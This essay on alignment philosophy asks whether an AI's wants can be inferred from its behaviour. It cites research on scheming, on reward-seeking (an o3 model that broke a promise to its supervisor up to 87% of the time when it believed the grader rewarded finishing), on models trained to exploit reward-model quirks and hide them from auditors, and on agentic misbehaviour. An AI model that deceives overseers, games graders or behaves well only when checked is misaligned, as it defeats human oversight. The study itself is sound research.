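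Neural networks often give correct answers on inputs they were not trained on. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers nearly everywhere else. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would be useless, but networks trained this way do generalize to new sums.

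Belrose and Pope also describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately rewarded image-classifying networks for failing on new data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. Their weights were close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right. Nobody could tell the good network from the bad ones by their behavior on the training data. So when we trust a network because it did well on a sample, we are also relying on our knowledge of how it was trained.

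The theory can help testers choose a better sample, because it directs them to inputs where rival interpretations predict different behavior. A test on 5,000 random code changes will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one input in a million. Suppose the testers instead guess what might set the fault off and write 50 changes, each with a 10% chance of doing so. They will then catch it with probability

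$$1-0.9^{50}\approx 0.995.$$

A reader's review of Belrose and Pope's essay gives the real example of a program that was trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of a video game level but learned to run right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this. But somebody first had to think of moving the coin, and the theory doesn't guarantee that testers will think of every such case.

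### Behaving well because someone is checking

Even a very large sample of a model's behavior may be biased if the model has a reason to look good. A reviewer that fears being caught makes the same decisions as one that cares about users whenever a check seems possible, including during tests.

Passing a test can even make the worse explanation slightly more likely. Suppose that 10% of models like this one behave well only because someone is checking. These models are careful, so they pass a long series of tests 95% of the time. Well-meaning models make honest mistakes and pass 80% of the time. Among the models that pass, the proportion that behave well only under supervision is

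$$\frac{0.1\times0.95}{0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.8}\approx 0.12.$$

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) worries about an extreme case in which a system does well in training to gain power later. He argues that a very wide variety of goals would give a capable system this reason to do well. He puts the probability of such behavior at 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

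A less dramatic possibility is that a model learns to do what its grader rewards. Much of current models' training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automatic program, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one produce the same outputs.

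To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, describing a world where the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
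3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

The documents covered only what the parties wanted and never how AI models responded, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The second party was necessary because a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. If $R$ is how often the model does $f$, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other party doesn't})-R(\text{other party wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

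It is positive if the model tends to side with the grader.

One experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then giving it a programming task it could complete only with that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

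| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version. The model also sided with the grader more on coding style as the run went on, while its choices between the other parties changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained on programming tasks until the models learned to cheat on the tests. On one style question, the measure rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models and from 2 to 15 in the other.

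The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. Still, the difference between 87% and 9% is hard to explain if the late version simply cared about keeping promises.

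A tester who saw only the copy that broke its promise 9% of the time might well have concluded that it valued honesty. The experiment refutes that inference, but it doesn't refute behavioral theories, because the researchers found the difference by watching what the models did. Stalnaker's definition suggests this kind of test. On his view, a desire explains what someone does *given* her beliefs, so we can learn what she wants by changing her beliefs and seeing what she does next.

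Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by changing its weights because they expected that it wouldn't believe such odd claims in a prompt, or would recognize a test. In one earlier trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Suppose no input could ever convince a model that the grader had changed its mind. Its policy would then not specify what it would do if it believed this, so two models with the same policy could differ on that point. This possibility counts against the claim that a perfect copy must want what its target wants, but the experiment doesn't show that any real pair of models is like this.

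Developers can also train a model to hide what it is doing. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers in training, and to conceal this. Four teams of people then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model that anyone can study. They first trained it on documents about some fifty supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for movie recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these quirks, and it also exploited five quirks left out of this second stage. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective. After that, automated interrogators almost never got it to confess, though they often had before.

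Marks and colleagues found that the model sometimes revealed information about the quirks when it wrote in a voice other than the assistant's. It did so in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about the assistant. In the replication, both methods failed almost completely after the researchers trained the model to conceal the quirks.

These models are good evidence against trusting what a model says about its own aims. But they are not evidence that an aim can be absent from behavior, since the replication kept recommending movies to people who hadn't asked for any. An interpreter who knew its full policy would see the pattern, though an auditor with limited time might miss it.

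*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often auditors miss such patterns. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to some country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only elicit behavior. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might well do better.

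A defender can say that a hidden aim must make a model behave differently somewhere unless the aim is harmless, so testers should keep looking. This is reasonable advice, but it concedes a good deal to the critics, because good behavior in front of a grader shows little about what a model wants if the model would behave well there regardless of its aims.

### A good fit and a rare disaster

An interpreter looks for the wants that make the best overall sense of a system. If common situations count for more than rare ones, a terrible response to a rare situation may not change which wants the interpreter attributes to it.

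Let $P(h)$ be the probability that situation $h$ comes up, let $m(h)$ be the probability that the model then acts against the want we have attributed to it, and let $H(h)$ be the harm if it does. A frequency-weighted measure of how badly the want fits is

$$\sum_h P(h)\,m(h),$$

while the expected harm is

$$\sum_h P(h)\,m(h)\,H(h).$$

Suppose two models each review a billion code changes. One makes 1,000 scattered mistakes that each do the company 1 unit of harm. The other makes a single mistake that does 1 million units of harm, by approving a change that gives an attacker the key the company uses to sign all its updates. Judged by the number of mistakes, "wants secure software" fits the second model a thousand times better, even though that model does a thousand times as much harm.

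Dennett's test for real patterns, which compares the lengths of descriptions, gives a similar result. Identifying the one exception among a billion changes takes about 30 bits. If a rival desire that predicts the exception takes over 30 bits more to state than a desire for secure software, the shorter description is still that the model wants secure software and slipped once.

One reply is to count every possible situation, however rare. Lewis considers what Karl would do after any possible evidence, and McGregor and colleagues require a policy to be optimal after every history, so neither ignores the exception. But this approach can treat ordinary lapses as evidence of strange desires. A woman driving her children home still wants them to arrive safely even if she falls asleep at the wheel. An interpretation that had to fit every movement of the car would misdescribe what she wants.

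It seems better to accept that a system can want something and fail to bring it about. This is true on any theory of desire. Even if the second model explicitly represented secure software as its goal, it could still have the defect that led it to approve the fatal change. So the objection shows that wants are the wrong thing to measure if the only question is how much harm a system will do, but not that behavioral theories are wrong about what wants are.

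Many dangerous exceptions are less accidental than this one, because they all occur in one unusual kind of situation. Nearly all of the safety training Anthropic gave the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is why Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved when it worked as an agent. They suggest that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Someone who had read a million of its chats could have concluded that it cared about ethics and been badly wrong about what it would do with access to a company's email.

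A defender can handle such cases by treating wants as relative to a context. Højmark and colleagues do this with reward-seeking, which they treat as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. A model might try to please users in conversation and graders when it writes code. The company should then ask what the model wants when it acts as an agent that can release software, and give little weight to how pleasant it is in a chat.

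### Apparent goals and inner goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished two senses of a system's objective. One is the objective that its behavior appears to optimize, and the other is an objective that the system represents internally and uses to choose what to do. A system with the second kind of objective searches through possibilities for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system," as Belrose and Pope quote the paper.

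The code-review model might appear to optimize software security while its internal search looks for the review that the overseer is most likely to write. Critics of behavioral theories say that the internal objective is what matters for safety. If we infer from the model's reviews that it wants secure software, and then cite that desire to explain the reviews, we have only described the reviews again. To predict what the model will do in a new situation, we need to know what produces its reviews.

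Belrose and Pope reject what they call "goal realism", the view that an AI system has a true underlying goal that explains its behavior. In the simplest version, the system has a slot for the goal and separate machinery for achieving whatever is in the slot, so an engineer could replace the goal and the machinery would pursue the new one. On their own view, *goal reductionism*, a trained network learns a collection of habits that different situations activate. People may then describe these habits as the pursuit of a goal if that sums up the behavior well.

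Critics argue that keeping goals separate from the means of achieving them is inefficient, because the system has to store knowledge that would be useful only for goals it doesn't have. They add that developers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts. They also argue that even a system with an explicit inner objective may not act as if it had that goal. In their example, a hospital planning system generates $N$ possible plans for an operation, uses a trained classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They think a more powerful version, with a much larger $N$, would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room over and over and never operate, rather than scheme to prevent lawsuits by blackmailing the hospital's managers.

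The example counts against the idea that an inner objective is what a system really wants, but it also supports the critics' point about prediction. Someone who watched the planner with a small $N$ would see sensible plans and might conclude that it wanted safe operations. They could not foresee the endless cleaning without knowing how the classifier works. So we may need to know about an inner cause to predict what a system will do, even if we would not call that cause a goal.

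Belrose and Pope also accuse goal realists of making the same mistake as Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't explain what a frog aims at when it snaps at a fly. In a pond, small black dots are usually flies, so frogs that aim at dots and frogs that aim at flies eat equally well. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner aim to explain. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to face, and training only has to do the same for AI systems. This is a good answer as long as the situations stay the same. But a frog in a laboratory full of black pellets may go hungry, and attackers have a strong incentive to put an AI code reviewer in situations its developers thought unlikely.

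Their own proposal is close to the claim about imitation. If the training data show someone pursuing a goal, and a model reproduces the data well, we can usefully describe the model as pursuing a similar goal. They admit that this does not settle which of the many patterns in the data will guide a model in unfamiliar situations.

Much of the later debate was about how likely scheming is. Carlsmith's *counting argument* is that many more goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well for its own sake, so training is likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that the network trained on 992 sums can't learn to add. They put the probability that future systems will start scheming by themselves at perhaps 0.1%. In the comments, Hubinger and the researcher John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the argument. Another commenter pointed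 out that if a system is aware enough of its situation, every goal fits the training data, since the best way to achieve nearly any goal is to give the right answers until training is over. If so, the fact that networks learn to add isn't reassuring, because a network that only adds has no reason to pretend. The commenter granted that the program that ran past its coin was far from capable of this kind of scheming.

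Belrose later said that the section on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", meaning a fallback for readers who still accept some form of counting. On this account, one can reject the counting argument and still be a goal realist. The dispute continues. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, returns to this style of argument and links to the 2024 essay.

Goal reductionism claims both that trained networks don't contain separate goals, which engineers may be able to check, and that a want is just a pattern of behavior. Even if the first claim is true of today's networks, the second doesn't follow, because wants might depend on a network's inner workings without being separate parts of it. Belrose and Pope acknowledge in a footnote that someone who likes reductive explanations could identify goals with brain states rather than with behavior.

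A want inferred from behavior can predict new behavior as well as describe past behavior. "This model does whatever it thinks reward models like" is a hypothesis about behavior, and it correctly predicted that the model built by Sheshadri and colleagues would exploit quirks left out of its later training, whereas a list of past answers predicts nothing. Newton's law of gravity similarly summarizes how things move and predicts new movements without explaining what causes gravity.

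Such a summary can fail when several causes produce the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The two kinds of model behave alike while a grader has power over them, but once the grader loses that power, the second kind has no reason to please it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Predicting what a model will do when supervision ends therefore requires finding out which of these motives it has.

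Examining a system's internal states may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard find problems with attempts to identify goals in internal states as well as in behavior, and researchers usually have to observe what an internal state does before they can say what it represents. In practice, critics and defenders would probably run many of the same experiments.

### Could a difference that never shows hurt anyone?

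Defenders of behavioral theories have a strong answer to all four objections. A model can harm people only by doing something, so if two models would do the same thing in every situation, a difference in their inner goals can't make one more dangerous than the other. Belrose and Pope say that a change in a system's goals would have "zero practical consequences" if the system would still act the same way whatever happened.

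For a copy that fully matches its target, we can prove a version of this. Put the copy and the target in the same position, in an environment that responds to their outputs by the same rule $\mu$. The probability of a history of inputs $s$ and outputs $a$ is

$$P(s_0a_0\dots s_n)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_0a_0\dots s_t)\;\mu(s_{t+1}\mid s_0a_0\dots s_ta_t).$$

The system affects this formula only through its policy $\pi$. If two systems have identical policies, every history has the same probability under both, and so does every harm that depends on what the system does. This holds whether the copy wants secure software, wants to write what the overseer would write, or wants nothing.

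By this argument, anyone who worries that a model secretly wants something bad should also be able to describe a situation in which that would matter. If they can, the worry is about behavior, and testers know what to look for. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the company should care, unless the hidden difference is a difference in feeling and the model itself could be worse off.

Matching an overseer's behavior guarantees only that the copy is as safe as the overseer would be in the same position, and most people have never had to review a million changes a day without supervision. The guarantee also requires a full match, and no company will ever know that it has one.

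A policy specifies what a system does on each input, but not how it will behave if its weights change. Suppose two systems copy the overseer perfectly, one by working out whether a code change is safe and the other by working out what she would write. They are equally safe as long as nobody alters their weights. But if the company trains both for another day on documents reporting that the overseer has become careless and approves almost everything, the first might go on rejecting leaky code while the second starts to let it through. Companies retrain their models all the time, and thieves who steal a model's weights can retrain it too. This limit hardly matters for a company that freezes the weights and guards them well.

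A defender could say that a day of retraining is also a situation, so the two copies do behave differently in some possible situation. Belrose and Pope's wording allows this, since they say only that a change in goals must make a difference to behavior "in some possible scenario." But identical policies guarantee identical responses only to inputs, not to retraining. If "situation" covers only inputs, two perfect copies behave alike in every situation, but a hidden difference between them could hurt someone after the next round of training. If it also covers retraining, a difference that never shows is harmless, but two systems with the same policy may want different things.
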